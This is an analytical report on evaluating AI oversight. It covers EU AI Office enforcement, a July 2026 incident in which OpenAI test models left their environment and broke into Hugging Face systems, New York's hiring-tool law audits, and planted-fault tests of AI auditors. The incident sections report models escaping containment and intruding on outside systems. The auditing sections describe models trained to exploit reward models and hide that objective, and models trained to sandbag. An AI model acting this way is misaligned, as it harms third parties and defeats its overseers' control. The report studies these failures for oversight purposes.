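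In its first four months, the Office has used the mildest of its formal powers at least twice and may soon go further. This shows that the Office is active, but not that it has found a fault that a company had missed or concealed, or that any model is safer as a result.

A lack of fines is not evidence that oversight has failed, either. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against X (formerly Twitter) within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

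Information requests are also limited as a way to find faults, because companies mostly return what they already know and are willing to put in writing. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Commission is now building secure test environments where it can examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

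This suggests a claim that reviewers could test when the Commission evaluates the Office in 2028: "By then, the Office will have tested at least one model from every developer of the most advanced models and compared the results with the developer's own." The claim would be false if the Office had tested models from only two of these developers, however many staff it had or letters it had sent.

### Incidents as tests of detection

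Serious incidents give outsiders a chance to see what an overseer missed. For each one, a reviewer should record:

- who found the problem first, whether the overseer, the company, a victim or someone else
- how long the problem had existed by then, and how much longer it took the overseer to learn of it
- whether the overseer could have known, given its powers and the information that others had a duty to give it

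In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, the developer, or any regulator did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. It had told law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Europe cannot defend itself with AI models it does not own*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, relaying Reuters, reported that OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face published its account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that OpenAI was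 unaware of the intrusion while it was happening.

How long the problem had existed depends on what counts as the problem. The intrusion lasted days, but the failure to keep models inside their test environment began earlier. According to an OpenAI technical report described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw models reach the internet without permission in about late May. About a month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. Counting from late May, the weakness lasted about six weeks before the intrusion, and people inside the company had noticed signs of it throughout.

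These earlier dates come from OpenAI. Fortune reports that the company asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the signs in May and June. To find out how long the problem had existed, a reviewer would need the original logs or an investigator with a wider remit.

The AI Office's enforcement powers had not yet begun, so it could not have compelled OpenAI to hand over anything in May, June or July, and it would be unfair to count the incident as a failure of enforcement. But the Act had required the companies to report serious incidents to the Office since August 2025, so July was a fair test of whether the Office learns of incidents from them.

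Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Commission officials, however, told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials were in a better position to know, but they were also defending their own institution. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also write, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the Office.

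Benifei's complaint is therefore probably wrong about the Commission but may be right about Parliament. The date OpenAI first contacted the Office would settle most of the dispute, but none of these accounts gives it. Either way, the Office did not discover the incident on its own.

The reporting system did worse with an earlier incident. In May, OpenAI models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. If the Office relies on companies to report, it can miss whatever they leave out. A reviewer should ask how and when it found out about this incident.

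It is also unclear how far the duty to report extends. As The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, the duties apply once a company places a model on the market, but an internal model that OpenAI had never released carried out most of the July breach. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

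The Commission reads the law more broadly, though not quite consistently. It told Soares that the duties cover a model's entire life, starting with its main training run. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the Act would not apply during testing, and would begin to apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. If the official is right, a company could see repeated near escapes during testing without having to tell the Office. The Office would then have no coverage of these near misses, however well its staff analysed the incidents they heard about.

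A log of incidents over several years would give a rough detection rate, which a single incident cannot. Suppose the log contains 20 serious incidents and the overseer found five of them first, a rate of 25%. This is likely to be an overestimate, because incidents that nobody noticed never enter the log. If there were another 20 of those, the true rate would be 12.5%. The log should also record separately the incidents that companies reported promptly. Prompt reports are valuable evidence that companies comply with the reporting duty, but they do not show that the overseer would catch a company that failed to report.

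### Whether anyone fixes the faults

An overseer can find a serious fault, publish it and see nothing change. The simplest way to measure correction is to check later whether the fault has been fixed.

New York State's Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, did this with a 2023 audit of how New York City governs its own use of AI, which is separate from the Comptroller's 2025 audit of the city's hiring-tool law. The 2023 audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled agencies including the police and the education department. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partially implemented the audit's recommendations as of April 2026.

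The city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun a process for assessing the risks of its tools. But it had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies used, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for handling public concerns. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools.

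The follow-up is good evidence that three years of ordinary follow-through were not enough to implement all the recommendations, but it is weaker evidence of how much risk remains. "Partially implemented" can mean nearly finished or barely started, and the steps a city finishes first are not necessarily the most important. A steering committee is easier to set up than an inventory, but without an inventory nobody can calculate what share of the city's tools has been assessed.

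The city's reply illustrates the problem. A spokesperson pointed out that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That number could have risen because agencies reported more fully or because they were using more tools, and in the second case the share they reported could have fallen.

The city also had to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse agencies' tools and take complaints. City Hall said over the summer that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six posts, but it had announced nothing further when City & State published its article.

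A stricter measure of correction would count only the fixes that pass a retest. Suppose the regulators of the two invented sectors each send their ten findings to the companies responsible. In each sector, the companies report that they have fixed eight, and a retest shows that six of the fixes work. Both regulators then have a correction rate of 80% based on the companies' reports and 60% based on the retest. But the six working fixes reduce the number of faulty systems by 30% in the clean sector and by only 1.5% in the faulty one. Reviewers should therefore report the correction rate together with an estimate of how many faults exist.

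### Whether harm falls because of oversight

Harm from AI can rise or fall for reasons other than how well an overseer does its job. Companies improve their products for commercial reasons and face pressure from courts and journalists, while people start using AI for new and riskier things. Comparing harm before and after a regulator starts work doesn't separate the regulator's effect from these other causes.

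A comparison group helps separate the effect of oversight from other changes. Suppose unfair rejections fall from 100 to 70 per 10,000 applicants after a city starts inspecting hiring tools. In a similar city without inspections, they fall from 100 to 80 over the same period, because vendors have updated their software. The best estimate is then that inspections prevented 10 unfair rejections per 10,000 applicants, not 30. If the rate had instead risen to 120 in the inspected city and 150 in the other, inspections might have prevented 30, even though unfair rejections rose.

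This reasoning assumes that the two cities would have changed by the same amount without the inspections. Reviewers can judge how plausible that is by checking whether the figures moved together in earlier years. They should also check whether the same vendors sell in both cities. If a vendor fixes its tool for the inspected city and ships the new version everywhere, applicants in the other city benefit too, and the comparison understates what the inspectors achieved.

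Random selection makes the comparison fairer. A regulator that can inspect only 100 of 1,000 systems could choose them by lottery, then have someone independent test both inspected and uninspected systems a year later. The lottery prevents the regulator from picking unusually good or bad cases. But companies that fear an inspection may improve without one, and the comparison would miss that deterrent effect.

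Small samples are also a serious obstacle. If 34% of 100 inspected systems are faulty, against 38% of 100 uninspected ones, the gap is four points, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of about seven. To detect a four-point effect with reasonable confidence, the regulator would need more than 1,000 systems in each group.

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, too few for a statistical comparison of this kind. Comparing companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice with those that did not could mislead, because companies chose whether to sign and the more careful ones may have been more willing to. Incident counts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents resembling OpenAI's in the weeks before and after the AI Office gained its powers, but the cause could be more capable models, more testing or greater openness.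 Incidents per 1,000 test runs would be a better measure than the raw count, if companies counted incidents in the same way.

For these companies, reviewers have to find out why each individual change happened. The order of events can rule out some explanations. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its model work and delayed a release while it re-evaluated its safety practices. Alabama's attorney general had just sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The Commission didn't ask about the incidents until October, so its questions cannot have caused the pause or the delay, although the approach of the EU's new powers might have contributed.

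Dated internal documents are the best evidence in such a case, particularly plans written before the regulator intervened. If OpenAI had already decided in August to isolate its tests more strictly, the Commission cannot claim credit. If the plans changed only after the October questions, and staff recorded those questions as the reason, the Commission has a much better case. Interviews are weaker evidence because a company may prefer to say it would have acted anyway, and a regulator may prefer to say the company would not have.

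## Re-checking a regulator's decisions and complaint channels

An overseer's own files leave out the faults it missed. A second team can find those faults through re-performance, which means examining the same cases independently and comparing its findings with the overseer's. If the overseer relies on complaints, a simpler test is to send some through the official channel and see where they end up. The New York State Comptroller tried both on the city department that enforces New York's hiring-tool law.

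### How to re-perform a regulator's cases

The first step is to choose which cases to re-check. Cases in which the regulator reported a fault have the most documentation, but re-checking them can only reveal false alarms. The sample also has to include cases that the regulator cleared and cases it never opened, because any faults it missed will be among them.

In the invented city from earlier, the agency examined 50 of 200 hiring tools and flagged eight. Suppose a second team checks all eight flagged tools, a random 21 of the 42 that the agency cleared, and a random 30 of the 150 that it did not examine.

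| Group | Tools | Re-checked | Unfair in the sample | Estimated unfair in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Cleared | 42 | 21 | 2 | 4 |
| Never opened | 150 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| **All tools** | **200** | **59** | **14** | **40** |

The team re-checked half of the cleared tools, so each unfair tool it found among them stands for two. Each one it found among the unopened tools stands for five. The agency therefore found six of an estimated ten unfair tools in the cases it examined, a detection rate of 60%, and six of an estimated 40 in the whole city, or 15%. Without this scaling, the team would report six of 14, or 43%, which matches neither rate.

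These estimates are rough. If a random half of the 42 cleared tools contains two unfair ones, the whole group could plausibly contain two to ten, which puts the detection rate between 38% and 75%. Re-checking all 42 would remove this uncertainty but would take twice the work.

The team re-checking a regulator's cases should not know what the regulator decided. A reviewer who knows that an experienced inspector cleared a tool may check it less carefully, or more carefully if they expect the agency to be bad at its job. Someone outside the team should remove the verdicts and correspondence from the files and shuffle the cases. If the review tests only the inspectors' judgement, their evidence can stay in the files. If it tests the whole inspection, the team has to collect its own evidence, because the files won't show a problem that an inspector missed by never asking for the training data.

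The reviewer and the regulator also have to apply the same legal standard, as it stood when the regulator decided. New York's law makes employers publish how often a tool selects people of each sex and race, but it sets no limit on the differences. A reviewer who counted a large difference as a violation would blame the department for not enforcing a rule that doesn't exist. The facts should also date from the time of the decision, which requires keeping copies of any web pages used as evidence.

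When the regulator and the second team disagree, the regulator may have missed a fault, the second team may have raised a false alarm, the law may be unclear, or the company may have changed something between the two examinations. The regulator should have a chance to explain each disputed case. A third person who knows the law should then decide the case from both sides' written reasons, without knowing who wrote them. Only the cases that go against the regulator count as misses. If most disputes turn out to be about unclear law, clearer guidance will help more than better inspectors.

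### Estimating what both sides missed

The second team will miss some faults too. Capture–recapture, which biologists use to count animals, gives an estimate of how many. A biologist marks and releases some fish, catches a second batch, and estimates the total population from the share of that batch that is marked.

Suppose the regulator finds 12 faults in a set of cases, the second team finds 20, and eight faults are on both lists. The second team found eight of the regulator's 12, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the faults, its 20 imply a total of 30:

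**estimated total = 12 × 20 ÷ 8 = 30**

The regulator's detection rate is then 12 out of 30, or 40%. Together the two lists contain 24 different faults, so about six are on neither list. With lists this short, the true total could plausibly be from 24 to about 37, even if the method's assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that the second team is as likely to find a fault the regulator missed as one it found. This is often false, because some faults are easier for everyone to see. Suppose there are 40 faults, 20 easy and 20 hard. The regulator finds half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones, which makes 12. The second team finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, which makes 20. On average, about eight faults will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy, and the calculation will give a total of about 29, which is 11 too low. The regulator's true detection rate is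 30%.

Faults that neither team can see are worse, because the estimate stays the same however many there are. If both teams read only the documents that companies publish, neither will find faults in the unpublished data, and close agreement between the teams is no evidence that such faults are absent. The second team should therefore use different evidence and methods where it can. It shouldn't concentrate on whatever the regulator neglected, though, because that makes the overlap artificially small and the estimated total too high. Another solution is to test the regulator on material whose faults are all known in advance.

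### The Comptroller's re-check in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool to choose between candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The audits report an impact ratio for each group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their rate divided by the men's, which is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but not to meet any threshold.

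The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The Comptroller's December 2025 audit covered the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. In that time, the department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

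These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had a formal enforcement workbook and an arrangement for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when deciding whether these companies had broken the law.

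If the department's one finding is among the 17, the department detected one in 17, or about 6% (95% confidence interval about 0.15% to 29%). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) instead describes all 17 as problems the department had missed. The rate would then be one in 18, which is also about 6%, with an upper confidence limit of 27%.

The interval allows only for chance, and it is calculated as if the 17 problems were separate tests of the department, which they may not be. An employer with a poor auditor can fail on independence, data and method at once, and an inspector who skips that employer misses all three. We would learn less about the department if the 17 problems came from eight companies than if they came from 17.

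#### How much the word "potential" matters

The auditors identified potential violations that nobody has ruled on. Some employers may have a good explanation, and others may have changed their websites between the two reviews. Timko and Schmidt describe the auditors as reviewing the department's evaluation, so the auditors probably knew its verdicts, which may have made them more inclined to see errors.

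But the department's detection rate would be low even if many of the 17 were false alarms. If only eight were real violations, including the one the department found, the rate would be 12.5%. For it to reach 50%, 15 of the 17 would have to be false alarms. The 6% figure may also be too high, because both sides were reviewing audits that employers had published and could easily have missed faults in the data behind them.

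Capture–recapture can't give a useful estimate of the total number of faults here, because the result depends on whether a single fault, the department's finding, is on both lists. If it is, the formula gives a total of 17, which implies that the auditors missed nothing. If it is on only one list, the formula divides by zero. A standard correction for small numbers avoids the division by zero, but it gives a total of 17 in the first case and 35 in the second.

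#### What the 32 companies can represent

All 32 companies had published a bias audit, because the department took their names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose researchers had been collecting the audits. The sample therefore includes no employer that used a covered tool without publishing an audit, which is probably the most serious way to break this law.

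So the 6% measures how well the department spotted flaws in published audits. The rate for all violations may well be lower, because the department rarely searched for employers that had hidden their use of a tool or never had it tested. At most 17 of the 32 companies, or 53%, had a potential problem, and fewer if some had several. But the sample can't show how common violations are overall, because companies that publish audits may be more careful than those that don't.

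### Test calls to the complaint line

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received hardly any. In September 2024, more than a year after the law took effect, a spokesperson said the department had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). RiskTemplate reports a total of two complaints up to June 2025, so both must have arrived in the last nine months or so of that period.

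The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint channel by calling 311, the city's general number for questions and complaints, with complaints about hiring tools. Only three of the 12 calls reached the right department, according to RiskTemplate. Operators sent eight to the state labour department and told one caller to complain to the employer. DLA Piper likewise reports that 75% of the calls were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt add that the city's system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

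Nine failures in 12 calls give a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 95% for the failure rate. Even at the low end of that range, the line was losing more than two complaints in five. Twelve calls were enough to show that the line was badly broken, but confirming a repair would take more. If the Comptroller repeated the test and all 12 calls arrived, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Measuring a failure rate near 75% to within ten percentage points takes about 70 calls, which is still much less work than re-examining 32 bias audits.

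Lost calls explain only a small part of why there were so few complaints. If one complaint in four gets through, two complaints mean that about eight people tried. At the lowest plausible success rate, about 5%, around 36 people would have tried in two years, in a city with millions of workers. Some complaints may also have come through the online form, in which case fewer calls were lost. Most of the people whom a faulty tool rejected must never have complained, and many would not have known that software had scored them.

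The losses at each step multiply. Suppose one in 100 wrongly rejected applicants suspects the software, one in ten of those complains, and one complaint in four reaches the department. The department would then hear from one in 4,000 wrongly rejected applicants. Repairing the phone line completely would raise this to one in 1,000. Better notices to applicants might do much more, but only research into why people don't complain could show whether they would.

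A thorough test of a complaint channel would use several realistic scripts and cover both the phone line and the online form. The testers should decide beforehand what counts as success. They should call at different times and in the languages that local people speak, without telling the operators which calls are tests. They should then follow each complaint to see whether staff record it under the right law, look into it and reply. A senior manager should know about the test, so that staff don't spend days investigating a fictitious employer.

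### What the department accepted and refused

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The point about resources may be fair. But the department would have seen little evidence even if non-compliance had been widespread, because it had looked at 32 companies with a method that apparently missed most of the problems, and had otherwise waited for complaints through a line that lost most of them.

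The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to explain more clearly how to file a complaint, train staff across its divisions, and track complaints from arrival to enforcement. It also agreed to consult the city's technology office, check that employers renew their bias audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

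Timko and Schmidt name three things that it declined to do:

- research why it receives so few complaints
- set up ways to find possible violations without waiting for a complaint
- fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had identified, although it might look at some of them

Ten recommendations accepted in full and one in part leave only two, so one of these three is presumably the recommendation it partly accepted.

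The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, but those it refused matter more because they would best show how much it misses. Research on complaints would show where they get lost. Looking for problems without waiting for complaints would cover some of the employers the department has never examined. Investigating the 17 potential problems would settle the disputes between the two reviews, and would also be the way for the department to prove the auditors wrong if it thinks they were. Without that investigation, the 6% figure remains provisional.

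Agreeing to a recommendation also doesn't guarantee that a department will carry it out. In 2019 the New York City Comptroller, the city's auditor, found weaknesses in how the same department received and investigated complaints under a separate law on sick leave. The department agreed with 18 of the 21 recommendations, and the Comptroller later checked whether it had implemented them. The state audit of 2025 needs a similar follow-up that repeats the calls and examines a new set of companies.

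#### Enforcement in 2026

Lawyers and consultants expected the audit to bring tougher enforcement. DLA Piper predicted more investigations and higher fines, and RiskTemplate told employers that the period of lax enforcement was ending. Both sell help with compliance, which gives them an incentive to predict tougher enforcement.

The department has become more active. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and that in September Levine announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The same month, the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards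 regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy as emphasising the enforcement of existing laws.

WilmerHale mentions Local Law 144 as one of those laws, but the enforcement cases it describes come from other areas, such as delivery workers' pay. The department has more capacity than it did when the Comptroller examined it, which weakens its argument that it lacks the resources to look for violations itself. But a large settlement over delivery pay doesn't show that the department has become better at detecting faulty or missing bias audits.

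The department's outreach on hiring tools looks thin. DCWP's public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, links to an online form that people can use to report a missing audit, summary or notice. The only public sessions it lists are from May 2023, before the law applied.

In October 2026 the mayor also proposed the POWER Act, which would let individuals and non-profits sue businesses over unfair, deceptive or otherwise unlawful practices, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). If the act becomes law and covers hiring tools, lawsuits could expose violations without the department's involvement. Individual applicants would still have to know about a tool before suing, so non-profits that can search many employers' websites would probably use the act more.

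### Employers that publish no audit

Two groups of researchers have tried to find out how many employers comply with Local Law 144. Their work shows how hard it is to count violations that a regulator never investigated.

Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), trained 155 students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. In the first round, two students searched for each employer separately, which reduced the risk of missing something because one searcher was tired. The researchers told the students to record anything that might be relevant, then checked it all themselves. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be bias audits were bias audits.

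The study found 18 employers (5%) with a published audit and 13 (3%) with a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, it found 14 audits and 12 notices. The researchers drew their list mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, but added some they had identified in an earlier search for audits. The share of ordinary employers with an audit is therefore probably below 5%.

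Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer is complying, and they reject the conclusion that 95% of employers broke the law. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have had an audit done and kept it private to avoid lawsuits. It may have sent its notices by email or post, where a website search won't find them. Or the documents may be online where nobody thinks to look.

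Only some of these employers are breaking the law. The most common difficulty in identifying them is working out whether the law covers the tool they use. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties because their managers treat the scores differently, which applicants can't see.

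The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, so even a careful search by trained people misses some. Another employer said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs in order to comply. In that case, the missing audit is a sign that the law changed the employer's behaviour, though not necessarily in the way the city council intended.

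Other missing audits are probably violations. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit showing impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may have stopped using the tool. In the audits that stayed online, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Employers with good results may be more willing to publish, which is another reason the Comptroller's 32 companies may not be typical.

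#### The 116 published audits

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 bias audits. The city keeps no public register, so they searched employers' and auditors' websites, compared lists with other researchers, and used each audit they found to look for others by the same auditor. Some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy, so they had to leave it out. A reviewer who wants to re-perform the department's decisions in 2028 will have the same trouble unless the department saves copies of what it reviewed.

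They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report says that over 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The gap between these figures doesn't show how many companies failed to post a required audit, because plenty of tracking software only stores applications or sends emails, and some of these companies may not hire in New York City. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that compliance was probably low, given that 25 companies were then known to have posted audits. She may be right, but the number of companies that should have posted one is unknown.

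We can't calculate a compliance rate from the Cornell study without knowing how many of its 391 employers used a covered tool. The 18 employers with audits would put compliance at 90% if 20 employers used one, but at 9% if 200 did.

A published audit can miss a disparity if it leaves out applicants whose sex or race is missing from the data. Gerchick and colleagues show that many tools that seem to satisfy the four-fifths rule might fail it if these applicants were included. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. It also selects 10 of another 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the tool selected 52 of 140 women and the ratio falls to 0.74, below the 0.8 the rule requires; if all 40 were men, the ratio rises to 0.98. Neither the department nor the Comptroller could work out the real ratio from the published summary.

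#### How a regulator could find the missing number

Researchers can only search for information and ask for it, while a regulator may be able to demand it. Accounts differ on how much power New York's department has. Wright and colleagues write that Local Law 144 doesn't let it investigate proactively or compel disclosure. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law does allow proactive enforcement, but that the department rarely used it. The department's review of 32 companies supports the Comptroller's view, since it wasn't a response to complaints. Unlike reading public websites, though, forcing an employer to explain how its managers use a score might require special power. WilmerHale says the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but in a passage about the department's general consumer-protection work.

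If the department can get answers, a modest random sample would give a useful estimate of compliance. Suppose it picked 100 employers with no published audit at random, asked each which tools it uses and how, and found that 20 were using a covered tool. The estimated share of such employers using a covered tool would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. If the 373 employers without an audit in the Cornell study were similar, about 75 of them would be in violation, and compliance among employers with a covered tool would be 18 out of 93, or 19%.

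The department would have to check some of the answers, because an employer that has misjudged the law or wants to avoid an audit will say that its tool isn't covered. It could, for example, ask every tenth employer to demonstrate its tool, and interview the people there who make the hiring decisions. The department has already agreed to use both methods in its investigations, but it has not agreed to look for employers that nobody has complained about.

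## Testing auditors with planted faults

In a planted-fault test, someone puts known faults into the test material, keeps a list of them and scores the auditor's report against the list. A fault that every auditor overlooks therefore still counts as a miss. Re-checking a regulator's cases cannot reveal a fault that both the regulator and the re-checker miss, even with capture–recapture.

The idea is older than AI. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends a laboratory samples whose contents the organiser knows, then checks the laboratory's results. Some organisers disguise the samples as ordinary patients' samples so that staff don't take extra care with them. In error seeding, programmers add bugs to software before testers examine it. Suppose they plant 50 bugs, and the testers find 40 of them along with 24 bugs that nobody planted. The testers found 80% of the planted bugs. If they also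 found 80% of the genuine bugs, the software had 30 genuine bugs, and six are still undetected. The estimate is wrong if the planted bugs were easier to find than the genuine ones, and tests of AI auditors have the same weakness.

### How to run a test

The designer should first list the kinds of failure the auditor is supposed to catch, then plant several of each, because an average detection rate can hide a kind of failure the auditor often misses. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested an AI tool that checks the assumptions behind studies of climate policy. The tool caught 86% to 91% of the flaws when a study gave bad evidence for an assumption, but only 45% when the study left the evidence out. A test of hiring-tool inspectors should therefore include files with no results for older applicants, as well as files with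 wrong results.

The designer also has to check that each fault has a real effect. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test on models that predict whether patients will die or become dependent on care. In some of these models, the researchers reversed the effect of one patient characteristic, such as age, and recorded how many patients' predictions changed and by how much. They also sealed the list of faults so no one could change what counted as a fault after seeing the auditor's answers.

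Someone other than the auditor's developer should plant the faults. *EnvOS* (2026) presents a system that checks records of what AI agents did on a computer. In its developers' own test, the system caught 24 of 26 corrupted records (92%) and accepted all ten clean ones. An outside AI agent then designed a new set. The system caught 25 of 39 corrupted records (64%) in that set and wrongly rejected three of 16 clean ones. The developers dispute 19 of the outside agent's expected verdicts, so some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key. A second person should check the key before the test begins.

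The test material also needs clean cases, to measure false alarms. The auditors should not know which cases are clean or, ideally, how many there are. They should have the same time, tools and access as in a real audit. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors had 90 minutes to find sabotage in the records of a research project, and they did poorly even with an AI-written audit report and a coding assistant.

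Scoring is easiest when the auditor gives a verdict on numbered items. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) does this with 50 claims from an AI-written research report. Researchers corrupt some of the claims, and an AI auditor labels all 50 as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counts as a detection, so a program can score the answers without interpreting them. Free-text reports need a rubric that sets which comments match which faults, and the designer should write it in advance. The rubric should also penalise false alarms. The sabotage test did not penalise wrong guesses, which gave its auditors a reason to list every suspicion.

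After the test, the designer should show the auditors which faults they missed and work out why. The auditors may never have looked in the right place, or they may have seen the evidence and dismissed it, and these problems need different remedies. The designer should also ask whether the auditors recognised any planted faults as artificial, and should not reuse the same faults with them.

### The hidden-objective game

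The best-known blind test of AI auditors comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to exploit errors in a reward model, a program that grades a model's answers during training. They then trained it to hide this objective. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes this model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. To pass the test, an auditor must identify the one motivation behind all of these habits.

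*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers later built a replica. These researchers trained an open model on invented documents and examples of the behaviour, then trained it again not to disclose what it had learned.

Four teams of people investigated the original model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. Access seems to have made the difference. A team that had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, succeeded. The team that could only send the model questions through an API, the interface that outside software uses, failed, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

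Three successes among four teams give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the success rate of similar teams. The result shows that people can find a hidden objective, but gives only a very rough idea of how often they would. The evidence about access is also weak. If access made no difference and one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

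Larger tests with people are difficult because nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics as nearly impossible. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) has the same limitation, since only one team tried to identify the models that researchers had trained to underperform on purpose. Shenoy and colleagues report that none of the ten detection methods did this reliably. That result is a warning about the methods, but one team's failure does not give a detection rate for auditors in general.

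### Automated auditors

AI agents can repeat a test from the same starting point as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic had an agent play the hidden-objective game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. On its own under realistic conditions, it won 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

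A different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model, found seven of ten planted behaviours. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 35% to 93%. People still had to read the many suspicious conversations it collected.

Anthropic used the hidden-objective game to both develop and test its investigating agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model. The company has since used the game to evaluate natural language autoencoders, a tool that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built to describe a model's internal activity in words. A good score on a test model with a published answer becomes weaker evidence as researchers keep reusing that model.

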